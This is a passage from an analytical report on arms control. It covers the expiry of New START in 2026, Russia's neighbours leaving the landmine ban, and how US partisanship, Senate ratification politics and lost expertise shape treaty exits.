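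Russia had never joined the Ottawa Convention, so its neighbours could not demand anything of it under the treaty. When a member of a treaty cheats, the others can demand a remedy, as the United States did, at least formally, over Russia's 9M729 missile. Russia's neighbours could have asked the other members of the convention for help, but it offers no assistance to a member facing an enemy that uses mines. It also has no way to relax the ban for a threatened region while keeping it elsewhere, so they had to either comply fully or leave.

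China's missiles put the United States in a similar position under the INF Treaty, but China had grown powerful after that treaty was signed. Russia was already known to have large stocks of mines when the mine ban was signed in 1997. The Baltic states joined the ban between 2003 and 2005, around the time they entered NATO, when a Russian invasion seemed remote and the alliance was a good substitute for mines. The ban depended on their confidence that they didn't need mines as much as on the stigma against using them. It has held in most of the world, where members don't have a neighbour like Russia.

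## New START: from suspension to expiry, 2021–2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 without either country withdrawing. Inspections had stopped almost six years earlier, and data exchanges three years earlier. The United States let the limits lapse largely because of China, which the treaty had never bound, much as Russia's neighbours left the landmine ban because of Russia, which had never joined it.

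### Three limits and how to check them

The treaty took effect in February 2011, after the US Senate approved it by 71–26, and gave both countries seven years to meet three limits: 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 missile launchers and bombers in total, including those out of service. Liang and Kimball (2026), in *New START on the Brink*, explain that the third limit was meant to prevent a sudden build-up. Without it, a country could have kept hundreds of spare launchers and loaded them when it chose.

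The treaty counted the warheads each missile actually carried, but it counted each bomber as one warhead, though a bomber could carry many more. A country could therefore have well over 1,550 weapons ready for use without breaking the treaty.

Satellites can show how many silos, submarines and bombers a country has, but not how many warheads each missile carries. Each country therefore declared its deployed warheads twice a year, in total and at each missile and submarine base. It also notified the other when a missile entered or left service, and accepted 18 short-notice inspections a year. According to the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the hosts declared the number of warheads on every missile at the base, and the inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads themselves. They could do this up to ten times a year.

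The inspections were good at exposing a large build-up but could easily miss a small one. If Russia had secretly added warheads to one missile in five, each inspection would have had a 20 per cent chance of finding an altered missile, and ten inspections would have had a chance of about 89 per cent. If Russia had altered only one missile in fifty, ten inspections would have had about an 18 per cent chance of finding one.

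A joint body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, met at least twice a year to settle disputes. The negotiators had tried to prevent disputes by specifying small details in advance. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026), they agreed that inspectors could bring flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive tape".

### Two days to spare

The treaty nearly expired in 2021. Donald Trump's first administration wanted a broader agreement that included China and covered Russia's tactical nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges and fell outside New START. China declined. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Trump offered Russia a short extension in late 2020 in return for a freeze on warheads and new verification. Russia was willing to freeze its warheads for a year but refused the verification. Trump then lost the election, and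 on 3 February 2021, two days before the treaty would have lapsed, Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin agreed to extend it by five years.

Inspections had already stopped by then. The two governments had agreed to pause them in 2020 because of the pandemic, and had paused the commission's meetings too. By the time the United States tried to restart inspections in 2022, Russia had invaded Ukraine. The Arms Control Association reports that Russia barred American inspectors from its nuclear sites that August, complaining that its own inspectors did not have equal access to sites in the United States. Western sanctions and closed airspace had made it harder for Russians to travel.

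In November Russia called off a meeting of the commission a day before it was due to start. The treaty required a meeting within 45 days of a request, but according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Suspends New START*, Russia refused to set a new date because of American conduct over Ukraine. In January 2023 the State Department found Russia noncompliant on both the inspections and the meeting.

### Putin's reasons

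Putin announced the suspension on 21 February 2023 in a speech that the Kyiv Post published in full. He said the West had helped Ukraine attack bases for Russia's long-range bombers and now expected to inspect Russian nuclear sites. OSW (2023), a Polish research institute, notes that he also accused the West of seeking Russia's "strategic defeat" and demanded that the treaty cover British and French nuclear weapons. Russia would resume its obligations only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and brought Britain and France into arms control talks.

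The war in Ukraine explains the suspension better than Putin's stated reasons do. By suspending the treaty, he could punish the United States for arming Ukraine, and by promising to keep within the three limits, he avoided a race to deploy more warheads while his army was fighting. Ukrainian drones did attack the bomber bases, but they first did so in December 2022, four months after Russia had barred the inspectors. The British and French arsenals were decades old, and Putin had extended the treaty in 2021 without mentioning them as an obstacle.

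The United States considered the suspension invalid but responded in kind. It stopped giving Russia its twice-yearly data in March 2023, and on 1 June it stopped sending notifications about its missiles and launchers. It also revoked Russian inspectors' visas and cancelled clearances for their aircraft, according to an Associated Press report in the Sentinel Colorado. American officials called these steps countermeasures, which international law allows a state to use to push a violator back into compliance. That label let the United States withhold information while maintaining that the treaty was still fully in force, but the steps did not persuade Russia to resume compliance.

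In June 2023 the Biden administration offered Russia unconditional talks on what should follow New START (Madhani, 2023, *White House wants to engage Russia on nuclear arms control post-treaty*). Russia would not treat nuclear weapons separately from the rest of the relationship. Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, complained that Washington wanted to pick the subjects that interested it and ignore those that mattered to Moscow. During the Cold War the two countries had often, but not always, kept nuclear talks separate from their other disputes. For example, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the US Senate never approved SALT II, a 1979 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons.

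### Did Russia stay within the limits?

Russia's last declaration, in September 2022, reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. Routine maintenance could have caused Russia to exceed it. A submarine returning from a refit with 16 missiles of four warheads each would add 64, so Russia would first have had to remove 63 elsewhere.

In January 2025, the State Department concluded with high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits in 2024. But it thought Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and "may have exceeded" it by a small number at times. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START* notes that in three successive reports, the United States could not confirm that Russia was within the limit. The department blamed the lack of inspections and data, though it admitted that some doubt would have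 remained even with them.

Dodge (2025) argues in *Next Steps in Arms Control?* that the United States would do better without arms control until it becomes more serious about punishing violations. American countermeasures did achieve very little. But Russia seems to have kept roughly to the limits for three years without inspectors, during a war in which it often threatened the West with nuclear weapons. Russia may not have wanted to deploy more warheads anyway, so this does not prove that the treaty restrained it. It does suggest that a limit can survive for a while after verification fails, if both sides still find it useful.

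Losing inspections can still increase arsenals indirectly. Michael Elliott, who represented the American military chiefs in the New START negotiations, told the Council on Foreign Relations that intelligence estimates would become less precise and commanders would "probably ask for more stuff". Suppose analysts who once knew that Russia had 1,549 warheads can now say only that it has 1,450 to 1,750. A cautious commander will plan for 1,750, even if Russia has added none.

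Russia also doubted American compliance. The United States had met the limits partly by converting some bombers and submarine launch tubes so that they could no longer deliver nuclear weapons. Russia complained for years that it could not confirm these conversions and that the United States had wrongly stopped counting several dozen of the converted launchers. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million to reopen submarine tubes after New START expired. The treaty did not require the conversions to be permanent, but the decision makes Russia's worry easier to understand.

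### An offer without an answer

On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep within the treaty's three limits for a year after it expired. The Congressional Research Service's *Extension of New START Central Limits* (2026) quotes his condition, that the United States do the same and avoid steps that would "undermine or disrupt the existing balance of deterrence". The condition was vague enough for Russia to invoke against Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield. Putin did not offer to restore inspections or data exchanges.

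Trump told a reporter in October that the proposal sounded "like a good idea to me", but his government never formally replied. In January he told the *New York Times*, "If it expires, it expires," and promised a better agreement. Foreign Minister Lavrov said on 20 January that the two countries had held no talks on the treaty, according to The Washington Times (2026).

Liang (2026) writes in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that American and Russian officials meeting in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed a last-minute arrangement to observe the treaty's limits informally for six months. The Kremlin confirmed the discussions, but the American government did not. On the day the treaty expired, Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" on social media. Six days later, Lavrov said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

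Unlike the ABM and INF treaties, New START expired without an American notice of withdrawal, because the two countries had already used its only extension. Trump did not have to accuse Russia of anything or defend a withdrawal to Congress and the allies. A fixed term gives governments a chance to update a treaty, but it also makes the treaty's survival depend on how well they get along when the term ends. In February 2021 a new American president wanted to extend New START, but five years later neither government had started negotiating a successor.

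Trump could have accepted Putin's offer quickly. The Senate had insisted in 2010 that further arms reductions be made by treaty, but the Congressional Research Service notes that a political commitment to keep the existing limits might not have needed a Senate vote.

### The American case for letting the limits go

Thomas DiNanno set out the American position in Geneva the day after the treaty expired, calling a treaty with only one other nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026" (DiNanno, 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). In the same speech, he accused China of a secret nuclear test. Secretary of State Rubio gave the figures behind the American position in *The Next Era of Nuclear Arms Control*, writing that China's stockpile had grown from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads and was on course to pass 1,000 by 2030.

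Although China's stockpile was still much smaller than America's, its growth led some to argue that 1,550 deployed warheads were too few. Their argument was that the United States has to deter Russia and China at the same time, and that its planners want to be able to hit the other side's nuclear forces. China has built at least 300 new missile silos since about 2020. A planner who assigned two warheads to each would need 600, more than a third of the New START limit, and the number of targets in Russia had not fallen. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, told the Council on Foreign Relations that he favoured a modest increase for this reason.

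Jane Vaynman, a former State Department adviser, replied that Russia and China would probably add warheads too, "and you're back with the same problem that you started with". Her objection is stronger for Russia, which had offered to stay at the old level, than for China, which expanded its arsenal while the United States was limiting its own.

DiNanno also complained that the treaty left out Russia's tactical weapons, which he said numbered in the thousands, and its new nuclear-powered cruise missile and underwater drone. The treaty had covered almost all deployed American nuclear weapons but only a fraction of Russia's stockpile. This was a serious defect, but American negotiators had failed to include tactical weapons in 2010, and the United States had accepted the treaty anyway.

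Rubio used Russia's violations to argue that the United States had to choose between binding itself alone and trying something new. "A treaty requires at least two parties," he wrote. That was a fair description of the inspections and data exchanges but not of the limits, which Russia had largely kept by the State Department's own account and was offering to keep for another year.

Democrats had also noticed that China's build-up had changed the threat. In June 2024 Pranay Vaddi, Biden's arms control adviser at the White House, warned that the United States might need more deployed warheads in the coming years. A change of president therefore explains less here than it does for the INF Treaty or the Iran deal. New START would have expired in February 2026 under any president, and Trump decided only whether to replace it.

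### The case for another year

Supporters of Putin's offer thought a year would give the United States time to work out its response to China and prepare to deploy more warheads, without also worrying about new Russian deployments. Opponents replied that the limits would prevent the United States from starting that work, which might take several years, and that one renewal would create pressure for another. They also doubted the value of a promise that nobody could verify on the ground.

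Rose Gottemoeller, the chief U.S. negotiator of New START, warned senators that Russia could quickly pull ahead of the United States if both countries began adding warheads. The Federation of American Scientists has estimated how many warheads each country could add to its existing missiles and bombers.

| Force | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 more, but slow and expensive | About 400 more |
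| Submarine missiles | 400–500 more in practice, over many months | 200–300 more |
| Bombers | Up to 800 weapons available, some within days or weeks | Hundreds, relatively quickly |

By these estimates, the United States could add at least as many warheads as Russia, so Gottemoeller's warning depends on Russia adding them faster. She may be right, since the American nuclear programme is already late and short of workers, but the Federation thinks Russia faces similar constraints. Both sides could add warheads fastest on bombers, though New START's rule for counting bombers would have allowed this anyway.

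A year's delay would probably have done the United States little harm. Its government had not decided to deploy more warheads when the treaty expired, and doing so would have taken months on submarines and longer on land. The delay would also have given it little certainty about Russia's forces unless inspections or data exchanges resumed. A smaller loss, but one that could matter in a crisis, is New START's ban on interfering with the other side's monitoring satellites. If a satellite now stops working, analysts have one less reason to assume a malfunction rather than the start of an attack.

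### Why three countries are harder than two

The United States and Russia could agree on equal limits because their deployed forces were about the same size. There is no obvious limit for an agreement that includes China. A limit of 1,550 warheads for each country would encourage China to keep building. A limit near China's present level would require deep cuts by the other two, and each would worry about facing the other two together. If China accepted a lower limit than its rivals, it would be agreeing to permanent inferiority.

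The United States also cannot match Russia and China combined if Russia insists on matching the United States and China combined. Suppose China has 600 warheads. The United States would need 600 more than Russia, and Russia would need 600 more than the United States, which is impossible. Three countries can settle on limits only if at least two of them give up the demand to match their rivals combined.

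China has so far refused to negotiate. It suspended nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan. After DiNanno's speech, its ambassador in Geneva, Shen Jian, said that China would not join nuclear disarmament talks "at this stage" and that the United States and Russia should cut first. The gap is even larger than 600 against 1,550, because China's figure is its whole stockpile, while the American and Russian limits left out thousands of warheads in storage. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that the United States knows what it would offer in return for Chinese limits, and suggests that the United States might have to give up parts of Golden Dome.

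Russia also wants more countries included. In Naharnet's *US urges new three-way nuclear deal with Russia and China* (2026), Russian ambassador Gennady Gatilov says that Russia would join multilateral talks only if Britain and France did too, which would mean an agreement among five parties. Trump told the *New York Times* in January that he would make a deal with Russia alone, but his officials kept calling for talks that included China.

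### From expiry to Shenzhen

By early December 2026 neither country appeared to have exceeded the old warhead limit, though nobody outside their governments could check. In Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (July 2026), Gatilov accuses the United States of wanting a "free hand" but concedes that Washington was not yet officially discussing an increase in warheads. The launcher limit may be exceeded first. The United States had declared exactly 800 launchers, the most the treaty allowed, and each of its 14 ballistic missile submarines has four closed tubes. Reopening them all would add 56 launchers.

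Russia kept asking for talks. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) quotes the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, as saying in September that negotiations would be long and meticulous. According to Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026), Russia and its military allies expressed regret in November that Russia's offer to keep the limits had failed. Russia had contributed to this outcome by turning down the American offer of talks in 2023.

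On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi also spoke about guardrails for AI. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the text of their four-point statement. The last point reaffirms that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. It contains no limits, cuts, inspections or dates.

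Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, traces the sentence about nuclear war to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985. In Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball points out that the United States, China and Russia had already repeated it in 2022, with Britain and France, in a statement that also named a world without nuclear weapons as the ultimate goal. The five countries have regularly discussed nuclear matters since 2010 without agreeing on any reductions.

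The declaration was still the first in which the leaders of all three countries jointly promised such a dialogue, and China's participation gave Trump part of what he had sought since 2020. But China had agreed only to discuss risks, which it had already done with the United States in 2023. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Putin told journalists afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it. A binding treaty would also need the US Senate's approval, and Trump's party had just lost control of Congress.

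## Leadership changes and party polarization as causes of exit

The US Senate approved the ABM and INF treaties almost unanimously, but it never voted on leaving either one. A president needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present to join a treaty, which almost always requires votes from both parties. Recent presidents have left treaties just by sending a notice. A single election can therefore undo an agreement that took years of bargaining between the two parties to approve.

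### Two-thirds to join, one person to leave

The American constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to end one. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) traces how the practice changed. In 1798 Congress ended four treaties with France by passing a law. For most of the nineteenth century, Congress or the Senate either authorised a withdrawal or approved it afterwards. In 1899 President William McKinley ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland without asking either body, and during the twentieth century it became normal for presidents to act alone.

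Defenders of unilateral presidential withdrawal compare leaving a treaty to dismissing a cabinet secretary, whom a president can appoint only with the Senate's consent but can fire alone. Opponents compare a treaty to a statute, which no president can repeal alone, because the Constitution makes both "the supreme Law of the Land". Defenders correctly reply that only the president speaks for the country to foreign governments, but the power to announce a withdrawal need not include the power to decide on it. In the nineteenth century, presidents delivered notices that Congress had ordered.

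The courts have avoided settling the question. When President Jimmy Carter ended the American defence treaty with Taiwan to recognise Beijing, Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. A trial judge ruled for them and an appeals court for Carter. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding who was right. Four justices thought the dispute was a political question, unsuitable for judges. A fifth, Lewis Powell, thought it was too early to rule because Congress had not formally opposed Carter. If it had, he wrote, "it would be the duty of this Court to resolve the issue".

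Goldwater, a conservative Republican, tried to stop a Democratic president from leaving a treaty. In 2002 the party roles were reversed when 32 House members, led by the Democrat Dennis Kucinich, sued over George W. Bush's exit from the ABM Treaty. A federal judge dismissed the suit because any injury was to Congress as a whole, and these members had no authority to sue on its behalf.

In December 2019, Congress came closer to the formal opposition that Powell had in mind when it required 120 days' notice before any withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty. An earlier House version would have gone further and blocked funding for a withdrawal unless the secretaries of state and defence certified that it met certain conditions. If the administration had waited 120 days after telling Congress on 22 May 2020, the treaty's own six-month notice period would have delayed the exit until March 2021.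 Joe Biden, who had opposed the exit and became president that January, could have cancelled it.

The Justice Department told the White House that it could ignore a law requiring it to notify Congress and wait before withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020) argues that the president alone carries out treaties and conducts diplomacy, so Congress may not make him wait before using a treaty's exit clause. The Congressional Research Service notes that previous administrations had said a president could withdraw without Congress's approval, but apparently none had publicly said that Congress could not stop him. Some members of Congress protested, but Congress took no formal action.

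In 2023 Congress tried again with a different treaty, barring the president from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. This was apparently the first such ban in American history. Executive Functions' *Can Trump Defy Congress and Pull Out of the North Atlantic Treaty?* points out that the reasoning of 2020 would make this law unconstitutional too. A court might disagree, and a 2012 Supreme Court ruling makes judges less likely to treat such a dispute as purely political. But a plaintiff would still need the right to sue, and Congress dropped a provision that would have authorised a lawsuit in its name.

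Congress could protect an arms control treaty in the same way, or the Senate could attach a condition when approving it. Such a condition was proposed for SALT II in 1979, but the treaty never reached a vote. But a rule like this would make it harder to leave when a rival really was cheating, so sceptical senators might refuse to approve the treaty at all.

### The Senate's votes

*The Ratification Premium*, by Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, compares how each party voted on the main nuclear treaties. The table lists the president who signed each treaty, though sometimes a successor was in office when the Senate voted. The Republican shares come from the paper, except for New START, where 13 of the 39 Republicans who voted were in favour.

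| Treaty | Signed by | Senate vote | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Kennedy (Democrat) | 80–19 (1963) | 76% |
| ABM Treaty | Nixon (Republican) | 88–2 (1972) | 98% |
| INF Treaty | Reagan (Republican) | 93–5 (1988) | 91% |
| START I | George H. W. Bush (Republican) | 93–6 (1992) | 88% |
| START II | George H. W. Bush (Republican) | 87–4 (1996) | 91% |
| Nuclear test ban (CTBT) | Clinton (Democrat) | 48–51 (1999) | 7% |
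| Moscow Treaty | George W. Bush (Republican) | 95–0 (2003) | 100% |
| New START | Obama (Democrat) | 71–26 (2010) | 33% |

Republican support for arms control treaties depended heavily on the president's party, so opposition did not rise steadily. Republican senators supported George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty unanimously less than four years after almost all of them had rejected Clinton's test ban. Democrats voted for treaties whoever had signed them. The partisan difference is sharper after the Cold War, since three-quarters of Republicans had backed Kennedy's treaty.

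Senate votes on treaties probably understate how much has changed, because presidents avoid votes they expect to lose. Obama never submitted the Iran deal as a treaty, and no president has completed a new nuclear arms treaty with Russia since 2010.

### Why hawks pay less

Kreps and colleagues use a model to explain why senators would trust an arms treaty more when it comes from a president who likes such treaties less. In the model, the president and a specialist in Congress know whether the rival is likely to comply, but a wavering senator doesn't.

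Suppose a senator thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Russia will comply with a treaty. A hawkish president would sign only if intelligence suggested that Russia would comply, so that signature would raise the senator's estimate. A dovish president might want to cut weapons even if Russia cheated, so the senator would learn nothing from that signature and the estimate would stay at 60 per cent. To win the vote, the dovish president needs an endorsement from a specialist with a hawkish reputation, who can demand something in return, usually more money for weapons that the treaty doesn't limit. This concession is known as the ratification premium.

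In the model, a hawkish specialist's endorsement is informative even when he gets something in return for it, because he would demand far more to support a treaty that he expected Russia to break. If he accepts a moderate offer, the treaty is probably safe.

Carter nearly managed this with SALT II in 1979. Senator Sam Nunn, a defence specialist from Carter's own party, wanted the military budget to grow by at least 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, but Carter had asked for only 3 per cent. On 12 December, Carter announced an increase of about 4 per cent. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan two weeks later, and Carter gave up on the vote.

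The contrast between the Moscow Treaty and New START is better evidence, because the treaties were fairly similar and only eight years apart. Senator John Kerry called the Moscow Treaty "as flimsy a treaty as the United States Senate has ever considered", but no senator voted against it. New START had stronger verification and required modest cuts, yet Obama had to promise $80 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear weapons and their facilities. He raised this to $85 billion after Republicans gained seats in the November 2010 elections. Senator Jon Kyl, the specialist whose support Obama sought, still refused, and Obama turned to Senator Bob Corker instead.

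Besides the president's party, Russia's 2008 invasion of Georgia was also a difference, because it gave senators a new reason for doubt. *Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* attributes the opposition to New START more to electoral competition than to ideology. Obama held the vote in December, after the elections but before the new senators took their seats, which made it politically safe enough for a few moderate Republicans to support him.

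Polarization raises the premium by widening the gap between a Democratic president and the senators whose votes he needs, and by giving the other party more to gain from his defeat. In the model, a senator who dislikes the treaty behaves the same way as one who only wants the president to fail, so it is impossible to tell from votes alone which motive was stronger. Either way, a Democratic president has more reason to avoid the Senate and make a non-binding agreement, as Obama did with Iran.

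Brookings' *Falling apart?* describes a fragile consensus behind New START, in which supporters of arms control accepted nuclear modernisation in return for the treaty. The modernisation programme has continued, but the treaty expired in February 2026. The bargain also did little to reduce partisan conflict. The Carnegie Endowment (2014) describes a long fight over the promotion of Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated New START. Marco Rubio, then a senator, opposed her because he feared that Obama would cut weapons without waiting for Russia, although American presidents had very rarely done so.

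If hawks can easily get treaties ratified, a Republican president should be the best hope for a new one. The model's exception is a president so hawkish that he rejects even the smallest cuts the rival would accept. No Republican president has signed a nuclear arms treaty since 2002.

### What larger comparisons find

A few famous cases could mislead, so it helps to compare many decisions. One comparison covers 24 American decisions between 1963 and 2021 to join, reject, extend or leave arms control treaties. The United States obstructed the treaty in nine of them, by refusing to sign, failing to ratify or withdrawing, and supported it in the other fifteen.

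The method, qualitative comparative analysis, sorts cases by yes-or-no conditions and looks for combinations that nearly always lead to the same result. It doesn't estimate how much each condition matters by itself. This comparison used four:

- The president was a Republican.
- The Senate had a strong conservative bloc. The measure multiplies the number of Republican senators by their average conservatism, as estimated from their votes, and uses the level of 1995 as the threshold.
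- The treaty was one-sided, because it favoured a rival, left out a major power, or both American parties agreed that a rival was breaking it.
- The Cold War was over.

Four yes-or-no conditions make sixteen possible combinations, ten of which had actually occurred. The analysis reduced these to four simpler rules.

| Conditions | Result | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Republican president, strong conservative bloc | Obstructed | Exits from the INF and Open Skies treaties; refusal of the cluster munition ban |
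| Democratic president, one-sided treaty | Obstructed | SALT II, the landmine ban, the nuclear test ban |
| Democratic president, even-handed treaty | Supported | New START |
| Republican president, weaker conservative bloc, Cold War | Supported | The ABM Treaty |

Conservative strength in the Senate therefore contributed to treaty exit only in combination with other conditions. Under Obama, Republican senators could block new treaties and demand concessions for ratifying New START, but they couldn't take the United States out of a treaty already in force without a Republican president.

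The rules fit 21 of the 24 decisions. The ABM exit is one of the three exceptions, and this is a serious gap because the comparison includes only three withdrawals. The comparison's measure puts the conservative bloc of 2001 below the threshold, so the exit looks the same as the signing of START I ten years earlier. Yet conservatives in Congress had campaigned against the ABM Treaty since the 1980s. A count of seats and ideology scores apparently does not measure how much a party cares about a particular treaty.

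The comparison also leaves out decisions to stay. Under the second rule, a Democratic president facing a one-sided treaty should obstruct it. Obama faced this situation after 2014, when both parties agreed that Russia was breaking the INF Treaty, and he stayed in the treaty. Because the comparison did not treat staying as a decision, his case could not count against the rule. The results therefore describe what the exits had in common better than they predict when a president will leave.

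A study completed in 2026, by contrast, found that the president's party made no statistically significant difference at any stage of a nuclear agreement, from creation through entry into force to termination. The study covers 86 agreements from 1948 to 2024, including promises to defend allies with nuclear weapons. Republican control of government, however, made ratification less likely, contrary to the common view among nuclear officials that only Republicans can get agreements approved. As polarization rose, the United States made fewer agreements, relied more on political commitments than on treaties, and kept its existing agreements less reliably.

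The two results conflict less than they appear to. The smaller comparison identifies which conditions occurred together when the United States obstructed weapons treaties. The larger one tests whether a president's party changes the odds on average across a wider group of agreements, including alliance promises, which both parties have usually supported. A party effect confined to a few contested treaties could easily disappear in that average.

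There are also too few exits to measure the effect of party well. Republicans have held the presidency for about 54 per cent of the time since January 2001. If party made no difference, the chance of all four American withdrawals falling under Republicans would be about 1 in 12. But Donald Trump made three of the four. If those three reflect his own attitude to agreements and are counted as one case, only two independent cases remain, and the chance rises to almost 3 in 10. The withdrawals therefore suggest that party matters, but they are far from proving it.

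A study of one country over time cannot easily show that polarization shortens the life of agreements, because polarization grew over the same decades in which the Cold War ended, Russia became hostile again and China built up its forces. Any of these changes could have the same effect, and they are hard to separate. The claim that polarization pushes presidents toward non-binding agreements is more convincing, because Obama's handling of the Iran deal is a direct example.

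### Turnover and the exits since 2001

A change of party most threatens agreements that the incoming party has already campaigned against. Bush and Trump each left agreements that a Democratic predecessor had kept, and Republicans had made their objections known in advance. They had promised missile defences since 1994, and 47 Republican senators warned Iran in 2015 that a deal might not survive. In October 2019 Senators Ted Cruz and Tom Cotton introduced a resolution calling for withdrawal from Open Skies. Both presidents stayed in many other agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the ban on chemical weapons.

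Democrats have not brought back the treaties that Republicans left. In November 2020 the European Leadership Network's *Open Skies* (2020) warned that rejoining the Open Skies Treaty could be complex and slow. It suggested that the new Congress pass a resolution declaring that the United States was still a member, on the grounds that Trump's exit had broken the law. Neither Biden nor Congress took up the idea. After Russia withdrew from the CFE Treaty in 2023, Biden and NATO allies suspended it. Democratic presidents have been more willing to stay in troubled treaties, but only up to a point, and they rarely have the votes to bring a treaty back.

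In the American system, leaving a treaty is easier than rejoining it. If a treaty's opponents win every second presidential election, and each president they elect has a 30 per cent chance of leaving, the treaty has a 70 per cent chance of surviving the first such president, 49 per cent of surviving two and 34 per cent of surviving three. Its supporters win just as often, but after an exit they need two-thirds of the Senate to rejoin.

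Changes of leader cannot explain Russia's exits, since Vladimir Putin ratified START II, the nuclear test ban and the adapted CFE Treaty before he backed out of all three. Dmitry Medvedev signed New START during the only break in Putin's presidency, from 2008 to 2012, but Putin kept much of his power as prime minister. Changes of leader don't explain North Korea's exit either, since Kim Jong Il led the country both when it signed the Agreed Framework in 1994 and when it left the NPT in 2003. In Russia's neighbours, parties that agreed on little else voted together to leave the landmine ban.

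American elections still influenced some of these decisions indirectly. Russia renounced START II the day after the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect, and it left Open Skies after the United States had left under Trump. So a rival can react to a change of leadership in Washington even when its own leadership stays the same.

Turnover can also produce agreements. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, collected about 225 arms control agreements made since 1713 and argues that political upheaval in a rival state can make a deal more likely. Suppose a government gains 3 points from a deal if its rival complies and loses only 2 if the rival cheats, because inspectors would catch the cheating early. If the government thinks cheating is 90 per cent likely, it expects to lose 1.5 points and has no reason to negotiate. A new leader in the rival state may reduce that estimate to 50 per cent,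 and the government then expects to gain half a point. Vaynman therefore expects former enemies to demand strict inspections in uncertain times, as Reagan did with Mikhail Gorbachev's Soviet Union in 1987.

This argument is about making agreements, but uncertainty about the future may help governments sign a deal and later help end it. Frequent reversals can also lead other governments to expect more of them. A survey study by Helen Webley-Brown and Lauren Sukin, summarised in Peace Research Center Prague's *New cross-national survey data*, found that polarization among the American public lowers foreign trust in the United States whichever party is in power. If they are right, a friendlier president cannot fully restore that trust. Iran's demand in 2022 for a guarantee that would outlast Biden's presidency fits this finding.

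Critics of arms control also worry about polarization. In *U.S. Domestic Polarization and Allied Assurance*, Dodge (2024) notes that centrists have disappeared from Congress. She cites a 2020 poll in which 80 per cent of Democrats but 60 per cent of Republicans wanted to maintain or increase the American commitment to NATO, the widest gap since the series began in 1974.

### The loss of arms control expertise

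Governments also need people who can negotiate agreements, check compliance and warn a president about the consequences of leaving one. For most of the Cold War the United States had an independent Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, though it was always exposed to political pressure. Kreps and colleagues describe how the Nixon administration purged the agency, partly to satisfy conservatives, soon after the Senate approved the ABM Treaty.

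In 1999 the State Department absorbed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. An under secretary was supposed to take over the agency's role as a senior independent adviser to the president, but the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace concludes that the government never fully carried out this plan. Democrats share the responsibility, since the merger took place under Bill Clinton. The Arms Control Association's *Who Will Lead the Effort to Reduce the Nuclear Threat?* cites a 2013 complaint by John Holum, a former director of the agency, that the Obama administration had not adequately dealt with the resulting problems.

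The second Trump administration has made further cuts. According to the Arms Control Association's *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*, Rubio, now secretary of state, planned in 2025 to merge the department's arms control and nonproliferation bureaus, which earlier administrations had reorganized four times since the late 1990s. In July 2025 the department eliminated 15 per cent of its domestic positions, according to a former official writing in The Steady State's *How the Secretary of State Degraded his Own Intelligence Agency*. Arms Control Today's *The Vanishing Infrastructure of Arms Control* (2026) argues that the country has lost not only an agency but also trained people, working routines, professional relationships and the ability to prepare for negotiations.

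These critics have an interest in the matter, because many of them come from the shrinking profession. It is also hard to blame any particular exit on a lack of experts, since Bush and Trump had officials who understood the treaties, some of whom favoured leaving. The causation may run the other way, because a government that expects no treaties has little reason to employ negotiators.

The loss of staff probably matters more for what follows an exit than for the exit itself. Negotiators had to settle hundreds of technical details for New START, and a new treaty that included China would involve more. A president who changed his mind would first have to rebuild a staff. The present administration thinks weapons will do more than diplomats to persuade China to negotiate. ExchangeMonitor's *Arms control head says continued weapons modernization will grab China's "attention"* (2026) reports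 that Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's arms control chief, told senators in March 2026 that modernisation, including 150 new B-21 bombers, would push China to negotiate. Even if it does, the United States will still need staff to conduct the negotiations.

### The conservative case against arms control

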